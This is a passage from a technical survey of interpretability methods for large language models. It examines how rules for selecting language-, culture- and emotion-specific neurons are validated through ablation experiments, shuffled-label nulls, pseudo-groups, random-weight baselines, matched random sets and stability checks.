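Rules can also legitimately disagree when their inputs differ. The entropy rule and DLN both find language neurons mainly in the first and last layers. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues counted about 7,000 in the second layer but around 100 in each of layers 5 to 47. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, instead studied the vectors that pass between layers in Llama 3.2 1B. They took 400,000 sentences from European Parliament debates, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and averaged the token vectors of each sentence.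 In the first, middle and last layers, between 98% and 99% of the sentences were closest to the average for their own language.

The language is therefore easy to identify from the middle layers, even though they contain few language neurons. This is possible because each layer adds to the vector it receives. Neurons in the early layers can add information about the language, and the middle layers can pass it on without needing language neurons.

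## What removing the selected neurons shows

Removing neurons selected for one language usually damages the model's performance mainly in that language. Culture is a harder case because different selection rules lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Culture neurons in three vision-language models

Zhao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in English about photographs, such as one of tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame seeds and jaggery. They split the questions for each of the 25 cultures in half, using one half to select neurons and the other to test the model. For each selection rule and culture, they set the gate values of the selected neurons, 1% of the model's total, to zero and tested the model on every culture.

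The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The figure before the slash is for the target culture, and the figure after it is the average for the others. The same random neurons were used for all cultures, so they have one figure.

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pangea-7B | LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation probability | +0.96 / +1.07 | +1.00 / +0.89 | −2.50 / −2.74 |
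| Entropy | +0.56 / +0.61 | −0.74 / −0.37 | −4.43 / −4.44 |
| Mean difference | −4.64 / −1.31 | −4.20 / −1.34 | −1.46 / −0.53 |
| Margin | −5.52 / −0.64 | −4.33 / −0.72 | −1.39 / −0.63 |
| Random | −0.19 | +1.02 | −0.50 |

Removing the neurons selected by the entropy rule changed 4.6% of Qwen's answers on the target culture, while removing random neurons changed 4.7%. A researcher who tried only this rule would conclude that Qwen has no culture neurons. However, removing the neurons selected by the margin rule caused a clear loss on the target culture and almost none elsewhere.

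In LLaVA, removing the neurons selected by entropy caused the largest loss on the target culture, but it hurt the other cultures just as much. Removing the margin and mean-difference neurons did less damage, although slightly more of it fell on the target culture.

Accuracy alone can also hide a large effect. Removing the neurons with the highest activation probability changed 17% of Qwen's answers but raised its accuracy by about a point, because the new right answers outnumbered the new wrong ones. Counting changed answers strengthens the case for the margin rule. Removing the neurons it selected changed 12.6% of Qwen's answers on the target culture and 4.3% on other cultures, about as many as removing random neurons did.

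The loss was still modest. Before the removal, Qwen answered about 57% of the test questions correctly, averaged over the cultures, and guessing would give 25%. The 5.5-point loss was about a sixth of that advantage over guessing, so Qwen kept most of its ability to answer questions about a culture after the removal of that culture's "culture neurons".

### How firm the averages are

Most cultures had between 100 and 200 test questions, which is too few to say much about any one of them. Each question contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the change in accuracy, depending on whether the model's answer became right, became wrong or stayed as right or wrong as before. If a fraction f of the answers change and there are n questions, the standard error of the change is at most

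√(f / n)

With f = 0.126, this is 3.5 points for 100 questions and 2.5 for 200. The real figures are somewhat lower because some answers change from one wrong option to another. For a culture with 100 questions and a true loss of 5.5 points, a measured loss of 11 points or of zero would not be surprising. When Zhao and colleagues treated the Indian groups separately, removing the Marathi neurons raised accuracy on Marathi questions by 4.0 points, a net gain of four questions out of 101. In a similar test of seven Spanish-speaking countries, Mexico had the largest loss, 6.8 points, or 11 questions out of 162.

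Averaging over 25 cultures reduces the standard error to about 0.6 points. The margin rule's gaps of 4.88 points in Qwen and 3.61 in Pangea are far too large to come from chance variation in the questions. In LLaVA the standard error is about 0.5, so the gaps of 0.93 for mean difference and 0.76 for margin are hard to distinguish from zero.

These averages also reduce the concern that the neurons were selected by chance because the dataset is so small. Removing neurons selected by chance would not lower performance on new questions about one culture more than on those about the others, as long as no photograph appears in both halves of the dataset.

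However, two of the three models are related, so they are not independent tests. Pangea's language component comes from Qwen2, the direct predecessor of the one in Qwen2.5-VL. The clear results therefore come from one family of models, and the only model outside that family gave a weak result.

### The same rules applied to emotions in speech

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman found larger effects when they applied the same rules to three models that recognise emotions in speech. Removing the 0.5% of neurons selected by margin or mean difference lowered performance on the target emotion by 12 to 15 points, while the average change on other emotions was between −2.0 and +1.8. The entropy rule again did badly. Removing the neurons it selected did practically no damage specific to the target emotion in two models, and the gap between target and other emotions was 4.6 points in the third, Audio Flamingo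 3. In that model, removing the neurons with the highest activation probability lowered performance by 34.6 points on the target emotion and 35.3 on the others, so these neurons were vital but not specific to any one emotion.

Part of the larger effect may be a change in which answers the model tends to give, because the answer options are the emotions themselves. If removing "anger neurons" makes a model less likely to answer "anger", its accuracy falls on angry recordings and rises on the rest, even if it detects anger as well as before. The small average gains on other emotions after removing the margin rule's neurons fit this explanation. The culture questions don't have this problem because their answers are things like the name of a sweet, not the name of a culture.

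Removing neurons selected on one collection of recordings often still impaired performance on the target emotion in a test on another collection. This makes it less likely that the neurons respond only to the speakers or microphones of the first collection. The effect was uneven, though, and least stable for neutral speech.

### Two controls that the culture study lacks

Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the procedure with shuffled culture labels. Doing so many times would show how far the average gap strays from zero by chance, including the effect of random variation in which neurons get selected. The standard errors above account only for random variation from the choice of test questions.

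The random neurons were also not matched to the selected ones by layer and activity. In Qwen, the selected neurons cluster in the first layer and in layers 6 to 8, while the random ones are spread over all 28 layers. A neuron in the first layer can affect every later layer, so removing the selected neurons might do more damage because of where they are. In the emotion study, random sets matched by layer had similar effects to unmatched ones in pilot checks, but nobody has shown this for culture.

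The lack of layer-matched controls matters most for LLaVA's entropy neurons, which are mainly in the earliest and latest layers. Their position might explain all of the general damage caused by removing them. Layer matching matters less for the margin rule in Qwen, because the neurons selected for other cultures serve as a control. They were selected by the same rule and are mostly in the same layers, yet removing them changed only a third as many answers.

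Removing random neurons usually does little damage of any kind, so comparing against them is a weak test of whether damage is specific. Kong and colleagues used a stricter comparison for the negative gate inputs that matter to grammar. In Llama 3.1 8B, they zeroed these inputs in the selected 1% of neurons and, separately, in enough other neurons (40% of each layer) to raise perplexity by the same amount. Only the selected neurons caused a large drop on the grammar tests. On eight tests of reasoning and knowledge, the error rate rose by about 4 points with the selected neurons and 11 with the others. Because perplexity rose equally in both cases, a general loss of ability cannot explain these differences.

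### Why zero does not simply switch a neuron off

Setting a neuron to zero removes its information, but it also inserts a value that later layers will act on. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. To separate them, they searched for the constant that does the least harm when it replaces a component's output:

a* = the value a that minimises the average loss when the component always outputs a

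Replacing a component's output with any constant deletes all its information about the input, so any damage beyond that of the least harmful constant must come from spoofing. Li and Janson tested whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small on a task about names. For the median component, the least harmful constant did 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the component's average, so most of the damage from zeroing came from spoofing. Zero is probably less disruptive for a single gated neuron, whose gate value is often close to zero.

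Replacing activations with their averages can do more damage than setting them to zero. Morcos and colleagues found this in their CIFAR-10 image networks. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, replacing the activations of language neurons with their average on other languages raised the loss 3.2 times as much as zeroing in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.3 times as much in Qwen3-4B. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value and runs its main tests with both zeros and averages. Zhao and colleagues used only zero, so another replacement might change their ranking of the selection rules.

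Setting each neuron to a normal value can still produce an abnormal combination of values. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a simple case in which the values of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the second neuron's value from the second input into the first gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its center. Replacing a value with its average can do the same. If the values always lie on a ring around zero, replacing the 1 in (0, 1) with the average of 0 gives (0, 0), which is in the empty middle of the ring.

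Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, because the resulting effect plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for this in interventions meant to flip an answer, for example from "he" to "she". In ordinary GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one kind of intervention on subject–verb agreement. Liu and Chen inserted new information instead of removing neurons, so these rates may not apply to ablation, but they suggest the problem varies a lot between models.

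Abnormal values explain damage more easily than they explain a gap between cultures, but they can contribute to a gap. A neuron selected for Mexico fires more on questions about Mexico, so setting it to zero changes its value more on those questions than on others. For language neurons, moving random neurons equally far did almost no damage, which rules out abnormal values as the main cause of the damage. The culture study has no such test.

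### Damage through a correlate

Removing neurons for a correlate of culture can produce a gap between cultures, just as removing neurons for Devanagari would hurt performance on Hindi. Suppose that 60% of the questions about one culture concern food, compared with 20% for the other cultures. A rule selects neurons that respond to food in general, and removing them lowers scores on food questions by 12 points without affecting the rest. The target culture then loses 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 points and the others lose 0.2 × 12 = 2.4. The gap is 4.8 points, almost exactly what the margin rule achieved in Qwen, even though none of these neurons is specific to any culture.

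The example is invented, but a researcher could rule it out simply by comparing cultures within a topic, or by selecting neurons on some topics and testing them on others, as Yamamoto and colleagues did with text questions. Zhao and colleagues did neither. Removing the neurons for Egypt also clearly affected answers to questions from Oromo speakers in Ethiopia, which hints at a shared correlate. The two groups might share landscapes, clothing or styles of photography, and the model might use some of the removed neurons for those.

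### Choosing the rule by its result

Zhao and colleagues judged their margin rule by the size of its gap on the test questions. Picking the best of several rules this way is another selection step, and it can inflate the best rule's gap even when the neurons were selected on separate data. If four rules were equally good and their gaps differed only by chance, the largest gap would on average be about one standard error too large.

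In Qwen, the bias is about 0.6 points out of 4.88, so it hardly matters. In LLaVA, it is about 0.5 points and the largest gap was only 0.93, so more than half of the evidence for specific culture neurons in that model could come from choosing the winner after seeing the results.

In the emotion study, margin and mean difference again did much better than entropy and activation probability, so their better results on the culture questions are unlikely to be luck. It is less clear which of the two is better, since margin had the larger gap in two of the three speech models and mean difference had the larger gap in the third. A fair way to choose between them in a new model would be to divide the data into three parts, one for selecting the neurons, one for choosing the rule and one for measuring the final gap.

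### When changing language neurons does not help

If a few thousand neurons are responsible for a model's ability in Hindi, adjusting them might improve that ability. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained each model on a task in English, then tested it in another language while holding that language's neurons at a constant value.

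In the XNLI task, the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the XQuAD task, it gives an answer found in a passage. The table shows results for neurons chosen by the entropy rule. Each cell gives the model's score when unchanged, with the neurons set to zero, and with each neuron set to its average for that language. XNLI scores are percentage accuracy, and XQuAD scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the expected wording.

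| Task and language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo 12B |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 / 79.8 / 79.5 | 80.5 / 79.2 / 80.4 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 / 74.4 / 75.2 | 76.1 / 74.9 / 69.8 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 / 68.5 / 70.4 | 66.8 / 66.9 / 66.5 |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 41 / 32 / 40 | 39 / 13 / 42 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 38 / 23 / 40 | 38 / 22 / 35 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 56 / 33 / 10 | 47 / 14 / 24 |

No constant that Mondal and colleagues tried raised XNLI accuracy by as much as one point. XQuAD scores rose by two or three points in a few cases and fell by much more in several others.

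Mondal and colleagues conclude that setting the neurons to zero raises perplexity but does little harm to task performance, and that zero may therefore not be a true "off" value. Their XNLI scores support this, but on XQuAD, zeroing the neurons chosen by the entropy rule lowered exact-match scores by 9 to 33 points. Zeroing was mostly harmless on XQuAD only for neurons chosen by a second rule, which was based on high percentiles of activation and picked hardly any of the same neurons.

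The contrast between the tasks fits the idea that many language neurons help a model write in a language. XNLI only requires choosing among three labels, while XQuAD requires an answer in Vietnamese, Hindi or Chinese. Holding Mistral's Chinese neurons at their average cut exact matches from 47% to 24%, but a score that gives credit for partly matching answers fell only from 74.9 to 74.0. The model was apparently still finding roughly the right answer but getting its exact form wrong.

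The selected neurons probably affect more than writing. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* also tested Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice reading questions. Replacing the activations of the neurons selected by the entropy rule lowered scores by 2.75 points in the target language and 0.07 in the others. With the paper's own selection, scores fell by 4.94 points in the target language and did not change in the others. On school mathematics problems, the paper's selection lowered scores by 9.44 points in the target language and 0.18 in the others.

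The failure to improve a language does not contradict these ablation results. Ablation tests whether a model gets worse without a neuron's normal activity, whereas Mondal and colleagues tested whether it gets better when a constant replaces that activity. A Hindi neuron already fires on a Hindi question, so holding it at its Hindi average adds little and erases the differences in its activity between tokens. Even perfectly specialised neurons could fail such a test. Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons also carry information about the task, which is possible, but the loss of those differences could explain the lower scores just as well.

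Their result does count against the hope that increasing the activity of a language's neurons will make up for a lack of training in that language. Adding to the activations instead of overwriting them is a fairer test of that idea, and the gains were also modest when Gurgurov and colleagues did this.

Training the selected neurons did not help either. Mondal and colleagues used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model's fixed weights, and limited the changes in the feed-forward blocks to the selected neurons. Llama's accuracy on Vietnamese XNLI was 80.1% whether they trained its Vietnamese neurons or randomly chosen ones. But they also trained the attention layers in these runs, which may have left little for training the neurons to improve.

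*Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that the experiment covered only three languages, all with plenty of training data, and trained added modules instead of the neurons' own weights. The objection about languages is doubtful because the tests included Urdu, but training the neurons directly might still work better.

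## Which controls separate real structure from selection effects

Every selection rule returns some neurons, and removing those neurons usually harms the model somewhat. The evidence for real structure is how far the result exceeds what the same procedure would produce without that structure. A first test is to check the neurons on new text, where preferences that arose by chance shrink. In other controls, the researcher removes one possible cause of the result, such as the group labels or the model's training, and repeats the procedure to see how much of the result remains.

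### Shuffled labels

To test whether chance could explain the number of selected neurons, a researcher shuffles the group labels among the texts, reruns the whole selection rule and counts the neurons that pass. Repeating this many times gives the null distribution of this count. The cut-off must be a fixed score, because a 1% quota selects the same number of neurons whatever the labels are.

Suppose 3,520 neurons pass a cut-off with the real labels and an average of 500 pass it with shuffled ones. Then chance could account for about 14% of the selection (500 / 3,520). This doesn't identify which neurons passed by chance, but a stricter cut-off usually removes a larger share of them than of the others. If 1,000 neurons pass the stricter cut-off with the real labels and an average of 10 pass with shuffled ones, the share that chance could account for falls to 1%. The shuffled counts can also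 vary widely between runs, because neurons that respond to the same texts tend to pass together. If they ranged from 50 to 3,000 around the average of 500, a count of 3,520 with the real labels would be much weaker evidence of real structure.

The labels have to be shuffled across whole texts, not single tokens. For example, a topic neuron might fire on every token in half of the texts and on no token in the rest. With two groups of 100 texts, each 500 tokens long, shuffling whole texts produces chance differences in firing rate between the groups with a standard deviation of 7.1 percentage points. Shuffling single tokens produces only 0.3 points, because each group then gets an almost even mix of all the texts. With a null distribution that narrow, nearly any topic neuron would look like a language neuron.

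Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that the choice of statistic can also distort the null. They searched about 32,000 directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in Qwen3-1.7B for those that were more active when the model generated text about philosophy and the mind than when it generated instructions for making soup or changing a tyre. The largest difference in mean activation was 31.55. They then shuffled the labels 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. It averaged 1.43 and never came near 31.55. The comparison is fair because each shuffled result, like the original, was the largest of all 32,000 differences.

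A standardised score, which divides each difference by the spread of the differences across all directions, would have given the opposite impression. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that this score was larger with random labels than with real ones. This happens because shuffling the labels shrinks the spread as well as the differences. For example, if the largest difference is 30 and the spread is 1, the score is 30. If shuffling reduces them to 1.4 and 0.03, the score rises to 47. The combined score for gendered neurons by You and colleagues could mislead in the same way, because it normalises each measure across neurons.

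The null in this experiment was probably still too narrow. The texts were 100 answers to each of 40 prompts, and the shuffle moved single answers, so each shuffled pool contained a similar mix of prompts. Moving all 100 answers to a prompt together would have given some pools more recipes and others more car repairs, which would have made the chance differences larger. The real result was 22 times the shuffled one, so the chance differences could grow a lot without matching it, but only a rerun could show how much of that ratio would remain.

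Some scores need a shuffled null because they cannot be negative. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, notes that its measures have an expected value above zero even when the variables are unrelated, so it permuted the labels, reran the modelling procedure and compared its results with the shuffled values instead of zero. The margin rule also produces scores above zero by chance. If chance alone spreads a neuron's activation probabilities over 25 cultures with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the top culture will lead the next by about 0.7 points on average.

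A selection that clearly beats shuffled labels is not a product of chance, but it could still be a product of script or topic.

### Pseudo-groups

Pseudo-groups differ in source or topic but not in the named concept. For example, someone studying French neurons could use the selection rule to compare French news with French encyclopedia articles. Both groups are in French, so any neurons the rule selects respond to a difference between the sources.

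Suppose 3,520 neurons pass when the groups are French and English, 1,200 when they are two French sources, and 500 when the labels are random. Source differences then account for about 700 neurons beyond chance. This estimate is useful for the French–English comparison only if the two French sources differ about as much as the French and English texts do apart from language. Checking each neuron therefore also helps, because one that prefers French encyclopedia articles to French news as strongly as it prefers French to English should not be called a French neuron. Pseudo-groups cannot expose a neuron that responds to accented letters, because every French source has them. Detecting such a neuron requires changing the writing itself, as the experiments with romanised text did.

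Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a similar control. They compared the philosophical answers with practical answers, and also with answers to the same kind of open question that lacked the philosophical vocabulary. A direction that responds to open questions in general should fail the second comparison. However, they ranked directions by the average of the two comparisons, so a very large difference from the practical answers could make up for a small difference from the other open answers. Requiring a minimum difference in both would have been stricter. The second comparison also used a small sample in Gemma-2-2B, where 47 open answers lacked the vocabulary and 1,953 had it.

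A study of medical question answering shows what can happen without this control. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in four models that distinguish hallucinated answers from correct ones. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5, and their detector for BioMistral-7B reached 0.81.

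That figure covers four datasets with very different hallucination rates. BioMistral hallucinated on 61% of the questions in one set of medical exam questions and 57% in another, but on only 4.5% of the automatically generated questions about research papers. A detector that ranked questions using only their dataset's hallucination rate would have an AUROC of 0.72, based on the published counts. Much of the success could therefore come from neurons that distinguish exam questions from research questions.

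The tests across datasets support this suspicion. A detector trained on the generated research questions scored 0.95 on new questions of the same kind, but 0.50 and 0.47 on the two sets of exam questions. Transfer was better in some directions for Llama-3.1-8B, where a detector trained on one exam set scored 0.76 on the other. So some of the signal probably concerns hallucination, and ranking the neurons within each dataset would be the simplest way to isolate it.

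### Untrained weights

One easy control is to replace the model's weights with random ones and repeat the selection procedure. A network with random weights has learned nothing about French, so if the rule still selects French neurons, their selectivity must come from the texts, the tokeniser or the architecture.

Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, did this for Tamil. They had trained a language model from scratch on text that was 58% Tamil. To compare its neurons with those of Google's Gemma 4 models, they ran 3,000 passages in Tamil script, 1,000 in Tanglish (Tamil in Latin letters, often mixed with English) and 2,000 in English through each model. They called a neuron selective for one kind of passage if at least 16 of the 20 tokens on which it was most active came from that kind. The table gives the share of active neurons that were selective.

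| Model | Selective for Tamil script | Selective for English |
|---|---|---|
| Agaram 2.5B | 44% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 14% | 29% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14% | 26% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 23% |
| Gemma 4 E2B with random weights | 2.5% | 0.05% |

Training clearly affects the count, since the trained Gemma models have more than five times as many Tamil-selective neurons, relative to their size, as the random model. The texts also influence it strongly. The random model (last row) had learned nothing, yet it has about 50 neurons selective for Tamil script for every one selective for English.

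The proportion of Tamil tokens in the corpus explains much of this. Gemma's tokeniser splits Tamil words into more pieces than English ones, so Tamil script made up 54% of all tokens. If a neuron's top 20 tokens were drawn at random, at least 16 would be Tamil in 1.5% of cases, which is more than half of the 2.5% observed. Agaram's tokeniser splits Tamil words into fewer pieces than Gemma's, which lowers the Tamil share to 45% and the chance rate to about 0.15%, far below the 44% observed. Kumaresan and colleagues note that they still can't attribute the difference between the models to the amount of Tamil in training, because the models also differ in architecture, tokeniser and other respects.

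Kumaresan and colleagues also counted neurons that responded to Tamil in both scripts, with at least three top tokens from Tamil-script passages, at least three from Tanglish and at most three from English. These neurons were no more common in the trained models than in the random network. The 44% may therefore be neurons for Tamil script rather than for the language, although 20 tokens per neuron give only a rough picture.

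A model with random weights still retains information about its input. In another test, Kumaresan and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's internal vectors to identify which of 300 Tamil words the model had just read. With random weights, the classifier was right 71% of the time for Agaram's architecture and 80% for Gemma's, compared with at least 98% for the trained models. Most of the accuracy with random weights came from the last token of each word, which is enough on its own to reach 63% and 69%. Comparing the trained models only with chance, which is 0.3%, would therefore greatly overstate the effect of training.

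The same problem affects automated explanations of what a unit responds to. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 directions per autoencoder. It was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the direction. For the larger models, its scores were about as high on the random copies as on the trained ones. When each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so that no token had a stable identity, the scores fell close to chance.

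This suggests that a direction in a random network can have a good explanation because it responds to one particular word. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a direction's activation over different tokens, which is low when the direction is active on only one or a few tokens. The entropy was low throughout the random networks, but in trained ones it rose from layer to layer. So the control distinguished trained networks from random ones once the researchers measured something that training should change. They stress that their result does not mean that autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models.

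Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They fixed some parts at their random starting values, or kept the autoencoder's directions close to them, and trained the rest as usual on activations from Gemma-2-2B. These restricted autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on automated explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 on reading out concepts from a few directions, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. Good scores therefore do not show that the directions are the ones the model uses. So a researcher cannot settle whether the single neuron is the wrong unit by showing that autoencoder directions are easy to explain.

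Kumaresan and colleagues asked AI agents to name the function of randomly chosen neurons from the contexts that activated them. The agents found one clear function for 30% of the Agaram neurons and about 45% of the Gemma neurons. They found none for any of 96 fake neurons, each assembled from the contexts of different real neurons, so they evidently did not invent patterns in unrelated contexts. But this weak control doesn't rule out that the agents were naming patterns like those Heap and colleagues found, which are real and need no training.

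### Matched random sets

Ablation and steering experiments need a baseline of random neurons matched to the selected ones in number, layer and activity. They also need many such random sets, because a single set may have an unusually large or small effect.

*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) used five random sets for each of 72 labels. The study steered models with neurons it had selected for a concept in both sound and text, then tested whether the effect looked like one more random draw:

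t = (T − m) / (s · √(1 + 1/M))

Here T is the effect of the selected neurons, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the random sets' effects, and M is the number of random sets. The selected neurons stood out for 43 labels, and for 42 after correcting for 72 tests.

With five random sets, a two-sided test at the 5% level requires an effect about three standard deviations from their mean. With 100 sets, two standard deviations would be enough. Some of the remaining 30 labels may therefore have real effects that the test could not detect. But the study drew its random neurons from all layers, so the selected neurons' layers may explain part of their advantage.

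Vankadaru and colleagues avoided that difficulty by comparing selected and random neurons within one layer. They ranked the neurons by how well each one alone separated hallucinated from correct answers, then trained a detector on the top k. The selected neurons gave clearly better detectors than random ones only in sets smaller than about 50, and random sets had caught up by about 300 neurons. The table shows AUROC for the best detector, 500 random neurons, and the whole layer.

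| Model | Best detector | 500 random neurons | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 |

Random neurons can do this well only if many neurons carry the information, which fits the view that the single neuron is the wrong unit. The selected neurons do better at first, which shows that some neurons carry more of the information than others. But the datasets could produce the same curve, because exam questions and research questions look so different that almost any few hundred neurons could be enough to distinguish them.

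Intervening on the selected neurons gave no clear advantage over intervening on random ones either. Changing the selected neurons moved the model's output by 0.012 on the study's measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant benefit over the controls, but several had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers in the test data, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Even so, the result is very different from that for language neurons, where removing the selected set does many times the damage of removing a random one.

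Suppressing equal numbers of neurons can disturb a model by different amounts, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen matched the size of the disturbance. They compared suppressing three of their directions together with adding random directions that changed the length and angle of the model's internal vector by about the same amounts. Suppressing the three directions replaced words with meaningless placeholders in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for the random directions. The random directions caused a different kind of damage, reducing the variety of words by about a third.

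If a selected set of neurons has a much larger effect than random sets matched for size and position, neither size nor position can explain the difference, though the concept the set is named for can still be wrong.

### Stability across seeds and datasets

A neuron that really responds to a concept should appear again when someone repeats the selection. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NeST* for "safety neurons", which they wanted to train to make models refuse harmful requests more reliably. They trained a classifier in each layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts and kept the neurons with unusually large positive weights.

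Repeating the selection with different random seeds for the classifier produced sets of neurons with an average Jaccard similarity of 76.8% over ten models. Two sets of equal size with that similarity share about 87% of their neurons. The lowest average was 63.3%, in Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the harmful prompts with another collection gave a similarity of 90.2%. Chance can therefore explain only a small part of the selection.

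Behrouzi and colleagues changed the harmful prompts but always took the harmless ones from the same collection of reasoning questions. Anything peculiar to that collection would therefore have separated the groups both times, which weakens their inference that the neurons respond to harmfulness in general rather than to one dataset. For example, if the groups differed in length, the longer prompts would have had more chances to produce a high value, because the method records each neuron's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Tone and subject matter could have a similar effect. A better test would replace both collections and add harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, such as questions about how bomb disposal works.

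A general weakness of stability tests is that confounds are stable too. When Verma and colleagues shuffled the words within sentences, most of the language neurons they had selected were still selected, but most dropped out when the script changed. A stability test also needs a reasonable number of units. In some languages, they selected so few units from a Gemma model's autoencoder that the overlap figures became erratic.

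Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a way to measure stability with a single dataset. It uses the bootstrap, which draws new datasets from the original one, with some inputs appearing several times and others not at all:

1. Draw a dataset of the original size, with replacement.
2. Run the usual procedure for naming the neuron and record the name.
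3. Repeat this, for example, 100 times.
4. Starting with the most frequent name, add names to a list until together they cover at least 95 of the 100 runs.

The result is a list of possible names for each neuron. A neuron is stable if its list has one name, but not if it has 15. Yan and colleagues tried this on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, with two existing methods for naming neurons. One gave stable and concrete names, while the other gave more varied and abstract ones. For language neurons, a researcher could resample whole texts, rerun the selection rule and publish how often each neuron was selected, since a neuron selected in 99 of 100 runs deserves more confidence than one selected in 55.

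They also worked out how many inputs a name requires. If the score is accuracy, the measured scores of all candidate names will, with probability 1 − δ, lie within

√( ln(2C/δ) / (2n) )

of their true values, where C is the number of names and n the number of independent inputs. With 1,000 names, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, this is 0.023. A name that leads every other by more than 4.6 percentage points is then almost certainly the best on the list.

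The best name on the list can still be wrong, because the method's guarantee assumes that the correct name is on the list and beats all others by some margin. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to respond to lung opacity (clouded lungs) but really responds to markings that one hospital puts on its scans. Every bootstrap sample would contain those markings. If "hospital marking" is not among the candidates, the method could return "lung opacity" 100 times out of 100.

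A finding can reflect real structure even when the selected neurons are unstable. Vankadaru and colleagues picked the 50 best neurons at different token positions and found almost no overlap, with a Jaccard similarity between 0.004 and 0.032. Yet the overall pattern of activity among the top 500 was very similar across positions, at 0.86 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical. The model may hold the same information in different neurons at different positions, in which case the information is real but a fixed list of neurons describes it poorly.

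### What each view predicts

For each of the four views, the table shows what to expect if that view is right about most of the selected neurons. It includes the script change and axis rotation from earlier sections.

| Control | Neurons are specialised | The rule creates them | Real but wrongly named | Wrong unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Few pass | About as many pass as with real labels | Few pass | Few pass |
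| Pseudo-groups | Few pass | About as many pass | Many pass if source or topic is the cause | Few pass |
| Untrained weights | Few pass | About as many pass | Many may pass if single tokens are the cause | Few pass |
| Matched random sets | Much less specific damage | Similar damage | Much less damage to the named group | Random sets catch up as they grow |
| Repeated selection | Same neurons | Mostly different neurons | Same neurons | Many neurons change, but the overall pattern is similar |
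| Changed script | Preference remains | No consistent preference | Preference disappears if script is the cause | Preference remains, spread over many neurons |
| Rotated axes | Neurons beat random mixtures | No advantage on new data | Neurons beat random mixtures | Random mixtures do about as well |

Shuffling the labels can distinguish the view that the selection rule creates the neurons from the other three views, but it cannot distinguish those three from each other. Repeating the selection cannot distinguish specialised neurons from wrongly named ones. A study therefore needs to apply several of these controls to the same neurons.

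### A study of one language

Serbian would be a good test case because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. A model's training data is therefore likely to include plenty of ordinary text in each script, and software can convert Cyrillic to Latin unambiguously. The study would compare Serbian with Bulgarian and Macedonian, which use Cyrillic, and with Slovene and Czech, which use Latin letters. It would leave out Croatian, which is so similar to Serbian that a neuron's response to it should not count for or against the neuron's name.

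The researchers would collect news and encyclopedia articles in each language, matched by topic, and convert the Serbian articles so that each exists in both scripts. Before selecting any neurons, they would check that the model translates both versions about equally well. They would then divide the articles into three parts, one for selecting neurons, one for choosing between rules and one for the final measurements. With 1,000 articles per language and source in the final part, the standard error of a difference between two languages would be at most 2.2 percentage points, even if a neuron responds the same way throughout each article.

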